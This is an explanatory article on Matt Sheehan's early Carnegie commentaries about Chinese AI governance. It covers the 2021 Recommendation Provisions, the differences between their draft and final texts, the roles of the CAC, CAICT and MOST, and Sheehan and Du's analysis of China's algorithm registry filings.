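# Matt Sheehan's early Carnegie work on Chinese AI governance, 2021–2022

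## What rules was China writing for algorithms in 2021, and how did Sheehan come to study them?

Matt Sheehan studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. In 2022 he published several short commentaries there on how China governs artificial intelligence. One from January sorts China's early measures by the government bodies promoting them. Another, published in December with Sharon Du, reconstructs what companies must tell the regulator about their algorithms.

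Sheehan's early Carnegie work deals with documents that Chinese regulators drafted in the second half of 2021, chiefly the Recommendation Provisions. These are rules on recommendation algorithms, meaning software that selects, ranks or targets what a person sees online. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls them China's first major binding regulation on algorithms. Earlier statements from Beijing had not set enforceable duties for companies. A 2017 development plan included a timetable for AI rules, an expert committee offered eight principles in 2019, and in December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

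### Sheehan's route to the subject

Sheehan came to Chinese AI policy through journalism. According to the Carnegie Endowment's biographical page *Matt Sheehan*, he lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, part of that time as the first China correspondent of the World Post. He then led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank.

Sheehan still signed as a MacroPolo fellow on 18 August 2021, and Carnegie introduced him as a new scholar on 4 October, so he moved between those dates. The draft of the Recommendation Provisions came out in the same period, on 27 August. In that introduction, the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* (2021), he recalls moving in 2010 to a "high-tech development zone" in Xi'an full of the offices of semiconductor companies that had closed when their subsidies ran out. China's later rise undermined the assumption, common in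 the Silicon Valley he grew up around, that government involvement only gets in the way of innovation. He thought that many people's refusal to take Chinese technology seriously had set US policy back by years, and he feared the same would happen with Chinese AI governance. He said he would work on two subjects at Carnegie, Chinese AI governance and US competitiveness.

Sheehan had published with Carnegie before the January 2022 commentary. In *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy*, published on 28 October 2021, Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) analysed a State Council plan for technical standards. They did not discuss AI rules, but their approach was similar: they read the document closely, then asked what a large and divided bureaucracy would do with it. In 2022 Sheehan also wrote about US chip controls, in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), and made an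 argument about Chinese innovation that he took up again in *How China Became an Innovation Powerhouse* (2023).

### The bodies involved

Four Chinese bodies recur in Sheehan's account, and their powers differ a good deal.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, can issue binding rules and punish companies that break them. The China Project's *Government announces three-year plan to tame China's algorithms* says the CAC has become China's most powerful internet regulator and censor under Xi Jinping.

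The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industry and telecommunications, co-signed the final Recommendation Provisions and helps enforce them in those fields.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, has indirect influence. It helps form policy, and it tests and certifies technology, including the "trustworthy AI" systems it began promoting in 2021. Sheehan (2022) writes in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* that observers often treat CAICT's views as the ministry's, but that MIIT's leadership had not yet issued its own policy document on trustworthy AI.

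The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) worked mainly through ethics guidelines, which companies and researchers were supposed to apply to themselves. It signed the three-year roadmap of September 2021 but not the Recommendation Provisions.

The formal order that put the Provisions into effect suggests that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was in charge. According to the CAC's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), the CAC adopted the text at its own meeting on 16 November 2021, the other three signatories agreed to it, and the heads of all four bodies signed on 31 December. The other signatories included the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer matters.

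### What the Recommendation Provisions require

The CAC gave both political and consumer-protection reasons for the rules. According to Qilu Evening News' *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), the regulator said that algorithmic discrimination, overcharging of loyal customers and designs that encourage addiction challenged "ideological security" as well as fairness and users' rights.

The scope is wider than the name suggests. Article 2 covers algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it or filter searches, and also those that dispatch work and make decisions, so a food delivery platform falls under the same rules as a video app. It covers only internet services, however. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology at Leiden, noted in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the rules do not address algorithms that government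 bodies use. (DigiChina is a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.)

The final text, translated by DigiChina as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), begins its list of duties with political ones. Under Article 6, providers must "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting content in line with its message. They may not use algorithms to spread illegal information, and must take steps against information that is merely "harmful". Article 11 requires them to set up ways for staff to intervene manually and to give prominence to approved values on front pages, in hot-search lists and in pop-up windows.

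Creemers thought this was new for the CAC. Chinese content control had long meant removing some material and producing other material, but now the regulator was dealing with the order in which people see things. Article 14 forbids providers to manipulate topic lists or hot searches to influence public opinion. Together, the rules require platforms to steer their hot-search lists towards official values but forbid them to steer the lists for their own purposes.

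Article 16 requires providers to tell users that an algorithm is recommending things to them, and to publish its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. Article 17 requires them to offer either a version that ignores the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags a platform has given them, and a provider whose algorithm has a major effect on a user's interests must provide an explanation.

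This probably gives users little in practice. Commenting on the draft, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, used the short-video app Douyin as an example. She pointed out that explicit tags are only a small part of how Douyin picks videos. Which clips a person watches, and for how long, matter at least as much, and it is unclear how the company could show all that concisely. She expected users' only real choice to be turning personalisation off, which few would want because the recommendations are the point of the app.

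**Workers and consumers.** Article 20 protects people whose work an algorithm assigns. Platforms must respect their rights to pay, rest and holidays, and build those rights into the systems that distribute orders and set pay and hours. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*, treat this as a case of public pressure influencing the regulator. Article 21 bars "unreasonably differentiated treatment" in prices and other terms based on a customer's preferences or buying habits. It targets a practice that Paul Triolo of the Paulson Institute described in the same DigiChina discussion, in which platforms estimated how much each customer would tolerate and charged more to repeat buyers or people with expensive phones. The word "unreasonably" leaves room for some personalised pricing, but the article does not specify how much.

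Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file information about them with the CAC.

The penalties are modest and do not apply equally to every article. For breaches of Articles 16 and 17, among others, regulators start with a warning or public criticism and an order to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they suspend its "information updates" and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (the maximum was about $15,000 at the time). For a large platform, the suspension would surely do more damage than the fine.

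The Provisions set no fine for violating Articles 6, 11, 20 or 21. Article 32 instead refers regulators to other applicable laws and rules, whose penalties may well be harsher than the Provisions' own fines. A courier's protection under Article 20 therefore depends on the strength of whatever other law a regulator can find to enforce it.

### From the draft to the final text

The draft had thirty articles and the final version has thirty-five. Comparing the final text with DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) turns up these main differences:

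| Matter | Draft, August 2021 | Final text, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies in charge | CAC alone | CAC coordinates; three co-signatories share supervision |
| Fake news | Label required on synthetic content | Label still required, plus a ban on generating fake news |
| Competition | Ban on self-preferencing and improper competition | Separate article against monopolistic acts and improper competition |
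| User tags | No "discriminatory or biased" tags | Ban removed |
| Explanation | User may demand an explanation and a remedy | Provider must explain and bear liability "according to the law" |
| Clear ranking rules | Compulsory, with a possible fine | Encouraged, with no penalty |
| Fines | 5,000–30,000 yuan | 10,000–100,000 yuan |

Some of the changes follow from the new signatories. Graham Webster, who listed the main revisions for DigiChina, thought the monopoly article probably reflected the market regulator's role. The article added less than it appears to, because the draft already prohibited improper competition, and the final text no longer mentions self-preferencing (a platform favouring its own products). The rise in fines was also foreseeable. Creemers had explained in August that a 1996 law capped the fines ministries could impose under their own rules at 30,000 yuan, and that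 a recent revision of the law on administrative punishments would probably allow higher ones.

Webster lists the removal of the ban on discriminatory tags but gives no reason. The ban was a general prohibition on sorting users in a biased way, whatever the platform then did with the result. The final text still bars the use of illegal or harmful keywords as tags, and Article 21 still covers unfair prices. The final text also adds an article on elderly users, which deals partly with fraud.

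For reading Sheehan, the most important change is to the user's right to an explanation. In the draft, users who *believed* that an algorithm had seriously affected their interests had "the right to require" an explanation and measures to "improve or remedy the situation". The final Article 17 replaces this right with a duty on the provider to explain, and to bear liability, when the algorithm has in fact had a major effect. In the Chinese text, "according to the law" (依法) qualifies both the duty to explain and the liability, so what a company owes a user may depend on other statutes. One candidate is the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature had passed a week before the draft appeared. According to a Chinese legal commentary in translation at CSIS, another Washington think tank, that law contains specific provisions on automated decisions.

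Although individuals lost a claim, the final version is tougher in one respect. The draft attached no fine of its own to the explanation clause, whereas the final text puts all of Article 17 under the 100,000-yuan penalty, at least where no higher law already applies. Toner's doubt applies to both versions: the techniques for explaining why a complex model produced a given result were immature, and Europeans had argued for years over a similar right without settling it.

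The CAC announced the final rules on 4 January 2022, as Xinhua's *China to implement new regulation on algorithm recommendation services* (2022) reported. Sheehan's commentary, dated the same day, quotes the word "remedy" from the draft rules.

### The three-year roadmap

Chinese authorities issued a broader plan, the Guiding Opinions, on 17 September 2021, between the draft and the final rules. Sheehan calls it a three-year roadmap for governing all internet algorithms. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), which reproduces the original alongside a translation, lists nine signatories: the CAC; the party's Central Propaganda Department; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, and culture and tourism; and the administrations for market regulation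 and for radio and television.

The plan set out fifteen measures to build a "comprehensive algorithm security governance structure" within about three years, by roughly the autumn of 2024. Officials would monitor daily how companies use algorithms and what effects they have. Specialist teams would examine the algorithms for technical flaws and for ideological and social risks, and the government would use a filing system to keep track of which ones existed. Regulators would press companies to disclose what their algorithms optimise for and to explain the results. The plan would also support Chinese-made algorithms and protect the intellectual property in them.

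The Chinese text of the roadmap instructs companies to set up a system of ethics review for science and technology. DigiChina's translation of that sentence omits the phrase, but Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) includes it. DigiChina also translates 可信 as "reliable" in "safe, reliable" algorithms, although CAICT uses the same term for "trustworthy" AI. Both details are relevant to Sheehan's argument that the roadmap contains traces of the other ministries' ideas.

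The roadmap's signatories addressed it to their own provincial offices to instruct them on what to work towards. Unlike the Provisions, it contains no fines and gives users no rights. Its first measure was to write regulations on algorithms faster, and the CAC adopted the Recommendation Provisions two months later.

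## Why did Sheehan argue in January 2022 that China's AI rules should not be ignored?

The CAC, CAICT and MOST each published plans for governing AI in the second half of 2021. In his commentary of 4 January 2022, Sheehan considered these plans together and argued that foreigners should take them seriously. He expected many people to dismiss them, writing that China's record of using AI for mass surveillance made it tempting to see them as "little more than a fig leaf" for human rights abuses.

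Sheehan does not dispute the abuses, but he argues that people who consider only the abuses will miss regulatory changes with major effects on AI development worldwide and on national security. Anyone who wants to compete with China's AI industry, cooperate with it or simply understand it therefore has to study those changes closely.

This does not answer the critics' main point. Schoenmakers (2021), in *How China Wants to Tame Tech’s Use of Algorithms*, asked Rogier Creemers about the government's own algorithms, which the Recommendation Provisions do not cover. Creemers said that Europe treats privacy as a principle that binds governments as well as companies, whereas Chinese rules nearly always serve a particular purpose, in this case a digital economy that works better for the population. He told DigiChina that recent Chinese laws had likewise given consumers and employees more rights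 while avoiding strong enforceable rights against the state.

In a thread on 12 January that covered the final text, Sheehan acknowledged that the rules do not address the surveillance of ethnic minorities, which he called a huge gap. His case for studying the documents is mostly about what Chinese companies will have to build, test and disclose, and it can hold even if the police change nothing.

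### Three bodies and their methods

Sheehan sorts the plans by the body behind each one. He thinks the three bodies differ in how far their work has advanced and how much power they have.

| Body | Method | Main documents | Maturity, in Sheehan's view | Weight, in Sheehan's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Binding rules for online algorithms | Recommendation Provisions; three-year roadmap | The most mature | The greatest of the three |
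| CAICT | Tests and certificates for AI systems | White paper on trustworthy AI; facial recognition plan | In its infancy | Influential, but MIIT's leaders have not committed themselves |
| MOST | Ethics principles and review committees | Guidelines on science ethics; ethical norms for AI | Not rated, but "the lightest" approach | Weakened by being out of step with hands-on regulation |

Sheehan considers the CAC's moves the strongest and the quickest to take effect. They also focus the most on how AI spreads information. Some of the duties they impose, such as spreading "positive energy", are specific to China. Others were relevant to debates among foreign regulators, especially the duty to explain an algorithm's effects to the people it harms and to remedy the harm. Helen Toner likewise told DigiChina that China was breaking new regulatory ground. She noted that recommendation algorithms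 are among the most widespread types of AI and that policymakers seldom discuss them.

Sheehan had looked at CAICT's work first. On 18 August 2021, nine days before the CAC released its draft, he wrote in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) about a white paper by CAICT and a research lab at the e-commerce company JD. CAICT had released the white paper that July during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to *More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021).

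The preface to CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents trustworthy AI as a global consensus and describes the remaining task as turning abstract principles into working practice. The paper names five characteristics of a trustworthy system. CAICT's Wang (2023), in *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices*, later attached engineering tasks to them, which give a better idea of what they involve:

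- *Reliable and controllable*: designers make sure that a person can take over, and engineers test the system's security and robustness (whether it keeps working under attack or in unusual conditions).
- *Transparent and explainable*: developers assess whether people can understand the system's decisions.
- *Data protection*: staff check that the company collects, uses and stores data lawfully.
- *Clear responsibility*: the system keeps logs, so that investigators can trace a failure.
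- *Diversity and inclusiveness*: developers use broad data samples and test whether the system treats users fairly.

The paper also recommends more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and caution in research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks.

In August Sheehan stressed that the five characteristics were ordinary. They matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and came close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The white paper also surveys foreign initiatives, from the G20's AI principles to projects at IBM. Sheehan took this as a sign that arguments made abroad about privacy and safety can indirectly reach Chinese policymakers, even at a time when Americans who criticise China directly are rarely listened to there. He doubted that this influence would curb the worst abuses.

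Sheehan found the emphasis on testing more promising. Contests such as ImageNet, in which programs compete to recognise what is in a photograph, had driven progress in computer vision by giving researchers a score to beat. He thought similar benchmarks for robustness or explainability might do the same, though he expected the first ones to be crude. The comparison works less well for explainability, because ImageNet pictures come with correct labels, while there is no agreed correct explanation of why an app recommended a particular video.

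CAICT had already begun to test products, working with the AI Industry Alliance, a government-sponsored trade body. In April 2021 it invited companies to submit their systems, and in November it issued its first trustworthy AI certificates, for facial recognition systems. Sheehan thought the scheme might speed up research into how algorithms reach their results if the tests were rigorous, but that lax tests would turn it into bureaucratic rent seeking, in which an agency gains money or influence from certificates that prove little.

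CAICT's separate facial recognition plan shows why the second outcome was a real possibility. Biometric Update's *Telpo joins Chinese facial recognition best practices group* describes the plan as an industry body that writes standards, runs tests and promotes self-regulation. The body claimed 100 members by 20 January 2022. Membership is at least partly marketing for a company like Telpo, which makes identity-checking terminals. The press release announcing its membership also advertised its laboratory accreditation and compliance with European privacy law.

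The choice of facial recognition also raises the fig-leaf objection again. A certificate may show that a camera system is hard to fool and handles its data carefully, but none of the five characteristics restricts who may use the system or whom they may watch with it.

Sheehan calls MOST's reliance on self-supervision the lightest of the three approaches. That description fits the ethical norms that the ministry's main AI expert committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, issued on 25 September 2021. The committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) lists six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, and eighteen specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. The full text, in AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives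 people the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from it at any time and to halt the system. The norms don't exempt government bodies, so on paper they reach further than the CAC's rules, but they contain no penalties or means of enforcement.

The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's earlier document, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), is stricter than Sheehan's label suggests. He describes it as guidelines that called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up ethics committees. The document, a draft for comment from 28 July, states that institutions working on AI "shall" set them up. Projects that pose high ethical risks to people would need a committee's approval. Violators could lose their funding and awards, and could be permanently banned from government-funded research. These penalties would hurt a scientist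 more than a fine of a few thousand dollars would hurt Alibaba. Sheehan is still right about who would do the supervising, since the draft gives employers the main responsibility for investigating their own staff.

Sheehan compared MOST's method to UNESCO and the OECD publishing AI principles and encouraging others to adopt them. He thought this approach would carry less weight in China, where the government was becoming more hands-on with technology companies. But the draft on science ethics gained powerful backing in March 2022, when the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version.

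### Why the CAC had the upper hand

Sheehan expected the three approaches to compete. He writes that Chinese ministries constantly push their own initiatives, hoping the central leadership will adopt them as national policy. He gives no examples, but Creemers told Schoenmakers about similar motives. Creemers said that new technology rules gave regulators a chance to win prestige, staff and bigger budgets, and that once one ministry acted, the others did not want to seem idle.

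Sheehan favoured the CAC in this contest because its approach was the most developed and suited the leadership's desire for firm regulation, and because it was the most powerful of the three bodies.

Sheehan does not discuss penalties in the article, a notable omission because the draft's fines were tiny. Creemers called the 30,000-yuan maximum "pocket change" for a company like Alibaba. He said the CAC could perhaps get around the limit by counting each affected customer as a separate infraction, which would make the total for ten million customers very large. But he did not conclude that the rules were unimportant. Chinese ministries often begin with light punishments to warn companies to change their practices, and the legislature may later write similar duties into law with much heavier penalties, as it had done for data protection. Creemers expected the same to happen with algorithms,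 perhaps through a revision of the consumer protection law. The final text tripled the maximum fine, but if he was right, the size of the fines is a poor guide to how much the rules would matter.

Sheehan also thought that the CAC could not succeed alone. The agency wanted companies to be able to explain their recommendation algorithms, but somebody had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation, and he expected CAICT to provide the tools and certificates for doing so. Many practical problems would first come up inside companies, in the ethics committees that MOST was encouraging them to create.

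CAICT did take on part of this role. Wang's slides from March 2023 include a workflow for recommendation algorithms that combines ethics review, filing with the regulator and explanations for users. Wang also recommends breaking up runs of similar content, which the CAC encourages in Article 12 of the final Provisions.

Sheehan cites the three-year roadmap as evidence that the bodies were already cooperating. He writes that the CAC was clearly the lead author, but that the other two ministries probably asked for the document's new references to trustworthy algorithms and to ethics review committees in companies.

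The Chinese original, which DigiChina reproduces, only partly supports him. The word for "trustworthy" (可信) appears once, in a general phrase about the "safe, trustworthy, high-quality and innovative" development of algorithms. Besides CAICT, the expert committee under MOST also used the word, listing "trustworthiness" among its six basic requirements eight days later. The word is therefore weak evidence that MIIT or its think tank contributed to the text.

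The case for MOST's influence is stronger. The roadmap requires companies to have an ethics review system, which matches the ministry's programme, although the text does not specifically mention committees. Article 7 of the final Recommendation Provisions goes further. In DigiChina's translation, it requires providers to establish "technology ethics review", and a company that fails to do so can be fined. MOST's idea was now in binding rules, which other bodies would enforce.

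Sheehan did not think the CAC's lead was permanent. The CAC is an internet regulator, and rules for self-driving cars or medical AI could give a ministry like MIIT the chance to take over. MIIT later moved into AI ethics as well, issuing trial measures on ethics review with nine other agencies in April 2026, as reported in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

### What other countries might learn

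Of the rules' possible effects outside China, Sheehan gives most attention to those involving explainability. If the CAC enforced its requirements, he argues, China would run some of the world's largest regulatory experiments on questions that European regulators had long debated. Chinese companies might have to try new kinds of disclosure and new methods of interpretability, the study of why a machine-learning model produces a given output. Their success or failure could inform Europe's argument over a right to explanation.

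Toner expected the same immature methods to make the right hard to enforce. A company can also disclose a lot of data without explaining much. Toner pointed out that TikTok, for example, already let users download all the data the app held on them, but they received a giant spreadsheet with thousands of rows of video IDs and watch times.

Resolving the disagreement depends on what explanations the regulator will accept. Companies have a reason to pay for interpretability research if officials insist on a real account of why an algorithm treated a particular person as it did, but almost no reason if a few paragraphs of general description are enough.

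The final text seems closer to the second case. Article 16 requires a general description, which an engineer can write without new research. Article 12 uses the technical term for explainability (可解释性), but only encourages companies to improve it. The strongest remaining provision is the duty to explain in Article 17, which is weaker than the user's right in the draft Sheehan discussed. He had qualified his claim with "if put into practice", which is an important condition. Toner's doubts look better founded, at least for the period before CAICT or another body could set a demanding standard for explanations.

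Sheehan's second reason for foreign interest is military. Governments want the AI in their armed forces to be robust, reliable and controllable, so that malfunctions do not threaten international stability. He concedes that CAICT's experiments were probably not ready for such high-stakes decisions, but argues that diplomats who might negotiate with China over autonomous weapons would benefit from knowing how Chinese engineers test for these qualities. This argument is more tentative than the one about explainability. The certificates he describes were for facial recognition systems, and he gives no evidence that the Chinese military used CAICT's methods.

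Finally, he suggests that if China manages to rein in algorithms, its approach could gain a kind of "soft power" and influence other countries' rules. Toner also thought that other governments would probably adopt whatever parts of the CAC's approach worked. But such influence would be hard to tell from coincidence. Creemers saw the EU's consumer protection plans as close to China's, and he attributed this to both facing the same problem, with only so many possible solutions.

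## What did Sheehan and Du find in the algorithm registry?

The Recommendation Provisions require some companies to file information about their algorithms in an online registry run by the CAC, which publishes only part of each filing. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) tried to work out what else the regulator was collecting. They compared the public entries with the registry's publicly downloadable user manual, which included screenshots of the form companies fill in.

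### Who must file, and how

The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", but the Provisions define neither phrase. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, lawyers at the Chinese firm Guantao, take the definition from another CAC rule. That rule covers forums, microblogs, chat groups, short video, livestreaming and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. They advise companies to read this broadly, since offering information to the public may be enough.

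Articles 24 to 26, in DigiChina's translation, set out the procedure:

1. Within 10 working days of launching the service, the provider files its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. The national or provincial office of the CAC has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it registers the algorithm, issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and explains why.
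3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry.
4. The provider reports any change within 10 working days, and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

Article 27 adds a security assessment under other state regulations, which is separate from the self-assessment report in the filing.

On this timetable, the algorithm is already running when the CAC learns of it, and registration depends on whether the documents are complete, not on the algorithm's quality. Pandaily's *Chinese Cyberspace Watchdog Releases Filing List of Information Service Algorithms* likewise notes that a filing does not amount to recognition by the regulator. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, concluded in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that registering an ordinary algorithm was "relatively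 easy and largely a formality".

Companies still have some reason to be honest. Under Article 33, officials cancel a filing that a company obtained with false material. In serious cases, they also impose the same suspension and fine that apply to breaches of Articles 16 and 17.

### The first thirty filings

The CAC released its first list on 12 August 2022, as The Star's *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) reported. It covered thirty algorithms. Linklaters' *China’s first batch of algorithm filings revealed* counts 24 companies and 37 apps behind them. The list itself, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), sorts the algorithms into five types:

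| Type | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation | 17 | Douyin's choice of videos and articles |
| Search and filtering | 4 | Baidu's detection of illegal content in users' posts |
| Ranking | 4 | Weibo's "hot search" list |
| Dispatch and decision-making | 3 | Meituan's matching of food orders to couriers |
| Generating or altering content | 2 | Speech-to-text in Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk |

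Several of these have little to do with public opinion. Linklaters wondered whether companies were eager to look obedient or provincial officials were interpreting the duty broadly. The Guantao lawyers' advice suggests the second explanation, but the registry's coverage was patchy. Alibaba's shopping app Taobao was on the list, while its rivals JD and Pinduoduo and the ride-hailing company Didi were not.

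The list has one line on each algorithm's purpose. The registry's website has a longer entry for each, usually a single page with six short answers, according to Sheehan and Du. They found the answers "almost completely devoid of meaningful detail". The Internet Governance Project similarly judged in *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) that the public information differed little from what Facebook and YouTube already offered about their own systems.

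Their example is the filing for Weibo's hot-search list, which ranks the topics attracting most attention on the microblogging site. Weibo adds together scores for search popularity (*S*), discussion popularity (*D*) and dissemination popularity (*P*), and multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient" (*R*):

score = (*S* + *D* + *P*) × *R*

Sheehan and Du say that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have more or less guessed this. An example with invented numbers shows how much the formula leaves out.

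| Topic (all figures invented) | *S* | *D* | *P* | *R* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity divorce | 600 | 250 | 150 | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Factory fire | 300 | 400 | 200 | 1.3 | 1,170 |

The divorce ranks first. But the formula does not specify how Weibo calculates each popularity score, including how much weight it gives a search relative to a comment. If Weibo halved the search scores, the divorce would drop to 840 and the fire to 975, putting the fire first.

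The time window matters even more. Suppose the figures in the table cover a whole day, and in the last hour the divorce gained 100 points before multiplication and the fire gained 600. A list based on only that hour would give the divorce 120 and the fire 780. Weibo could use any of these methods and describe it with the same formula.

Staff can also change the list after the calculation. If they deleted the fire and moved a government announcement with a score of 500 to the top, the formula would still describe the scores but no longer explain the list.

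Weibo had described interventions like these a year before the registry's first list came out. In *Weibo Denies Top 50 List Is Commercially Manipulated*, Zhang (2021) reports that the company said it recalculated popularity every minute, filtered out paid commenters, allowed each entertainment star only one topic on the list, and gave priority to official news outlets during public emergencies. Readers can't work out these practices from the formula, or decisions like the one that got Weibo into trouble in June 2020, when it had to freeze the list for a week after removing content about an Alibaba executive's alleged affair.

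Outsiders can learn from watching the list. In *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site*, Cui and Kertész (2023) measured when hashtags appeared on it, how long they stayed and how they rose and fell, and found anomalies in those patterns.

Douyin disclosed more in its filing than Weibo did. In the entry, translated in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, Douyin lists the behaviour that its app tracks, including clicks, viewing time and "dislikes". It says that a deep-learning model (a large neural network trained on data) estimates how likely a user is to interact with each item. It also describes a mechanism against "information cocoons", which mixes in subjects the user seldom watches and one random item. Douyin does not disclose what share the unfamiliar subjects get, so readers cannot tell from the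 filing whether the mechanism makes any difference. Still, Sheehan and Du's verdict is a little harsh on this entry.

### What the manual adds

The screenshots in the user manual showed that companies were giving the CAC more than it published. They did not show the whole form:

| Part of the form | Visible in the manual | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fields for the names of open-source and self-built datasets, and for their sources | Whether companies have to fill them in |
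| Input data | Questions about biometric and other personal information | How the company uses that information |
| Security self-assessment | An upload button for a PDF file | The contents, and the meaning of "security" |
| Algorithm strategy | The title only | The questions |
| Risks and prevention | The title only | The questions |

Sheehan and Du could only guess what went into the self-assessment. They thought it might cover control of public expression, because the Provisions largely concern the spread of information and some companies had registered algorithms for finding and removing illegal content. They thought it could just as well cover the misuse of generative AI or adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a model. They did not know whether the reports were cursory or thorough.

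The training-data fields are their most concrete finding and also the most doubtful. Sheehan and Du say companies had to list their training datasets. Pekingnology, which had gone through the same manual in August, reports that this part was optional and that companies could leave it entirely blank. The CAC may have changed the form by December. If it didn't, Pekingnology is more likely to be right, because it is easier to overlook the word "optional" than to imagine it. Article 24 also doesn't mention training data, although its list of contents ends with "other such information".

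The two readings also differ on personal data. Sheehan and Du have "biometric or other personal information", while Pekingnology has two yes-or-no questions, one about biometrics and one about identity information. Under Pekingnology's narrower wording, a company whose app bases its recommendations entirely on a person's viewing habits might truthfully answer no to both.

Some of the new information had already appeared in the press. In August, a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times (2022) reported that the unpublished part of a filing included a security self-appraisal, the use of biometric or identity data, and the sources of training data. Sheehan and Du contributed mainly by showing where the evidence for this came from and using it to judge what the registry could do.

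They concluded that the registry required more information than people had thought, because the public entries left out the dataset fields and the self-assessment. But it required less than some observers had believed, because they assumed that the government now had the algorithms themselves. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, for instance, describes the CAC as having "gained access to the algorithms" and argues that the regulator therefore effectively had TikTok's too, because ByteDance uses the same technology in TikTok and Douyin.

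Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over code, and they say further reporting supports this. This is probably true of the filing itself. Article 24 requires a report and some descriptions, and the screenshots show no place for code, though two sections of the form remain unseen.

But the CAC can also get information outside the filing. Article 28 requires companies to give inspectors the "necessary technical, data, etc., support and assistance". Zhai Wei, a competition law scholar in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the CAC required only basic information but might seek more when investigating alleged violations. So a company that kept its code out of the registry could still have to show it to an inspector.

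Chinese lawyers have had trouble with the form as well. Guangzhou's official guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents for a filing: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company manages algorithm security, the self-assessment and the text for publication. But Liu (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that the limits of what companies must submit remain unclear, and that the system lacks a proper mechanism for public disclosure.

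### Comparisons with Europe and with model cards

Sheehan and Du thought the closest foreign parallel was the EU's then-new Digital Services Act, which requires more transparency about recommendation algorithms and audits of them. They could not take the comparison far, because nobody had yet seen what companies would disclose under the Act. One difference is that the Chinese filing relies on the company's self-assessment rather than an audit. Article 28 of the Chinese regulation lets the CAC and other agencies carry out their own security assessments, but these are separate from the filing.

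Sheehan and Du say more about model cards, short documents that developers publish to explain what a machine-learning model is for and how well it works. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced the idea. Like the registry, many model cards cover a model's design, its uses, its training data and any sensitive information it handles.

Model cards, however, focus more on performance and often compare results across groups of people. The card for a face-recognition system might give separate error rates for men and women, so a buyer could see whether the system worked less well for one group. The visible part of the Chinese form does not call for such a comparison. Sheehan and Du acknowledge some overlap, since a model card may discuss security and some Chinese filings address harm to vulnerable groups, such as migrant food-delivery workers.

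The bigger difference between the registry and model cards is who can judge an algorithm. Experts and ordinary readers can use the same model card, whereas the registry has one version for the government and a much less detailed one for the public. Sheehan and Du point out that the government assesses bias itself, without inviting Chinese citizens to do so, and decides what counts as a security risk. In their view, this strengthens the Communist Party's position as the "ultimate arbiter". The final Provisions fit this pattern because they dropped the draft's ban on discriminatory user tags. But the secret self-assessments may discuss bias, so the comparison is most reliable for what the public can see.

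### Can the regulator use what it collects?

Like Toner, Sheehan and Du doubted that anyone could make complex algorithms transparent in a useful way. They thought it unclear when, if ever, interpretability research would be good enough for regulators to rely on.

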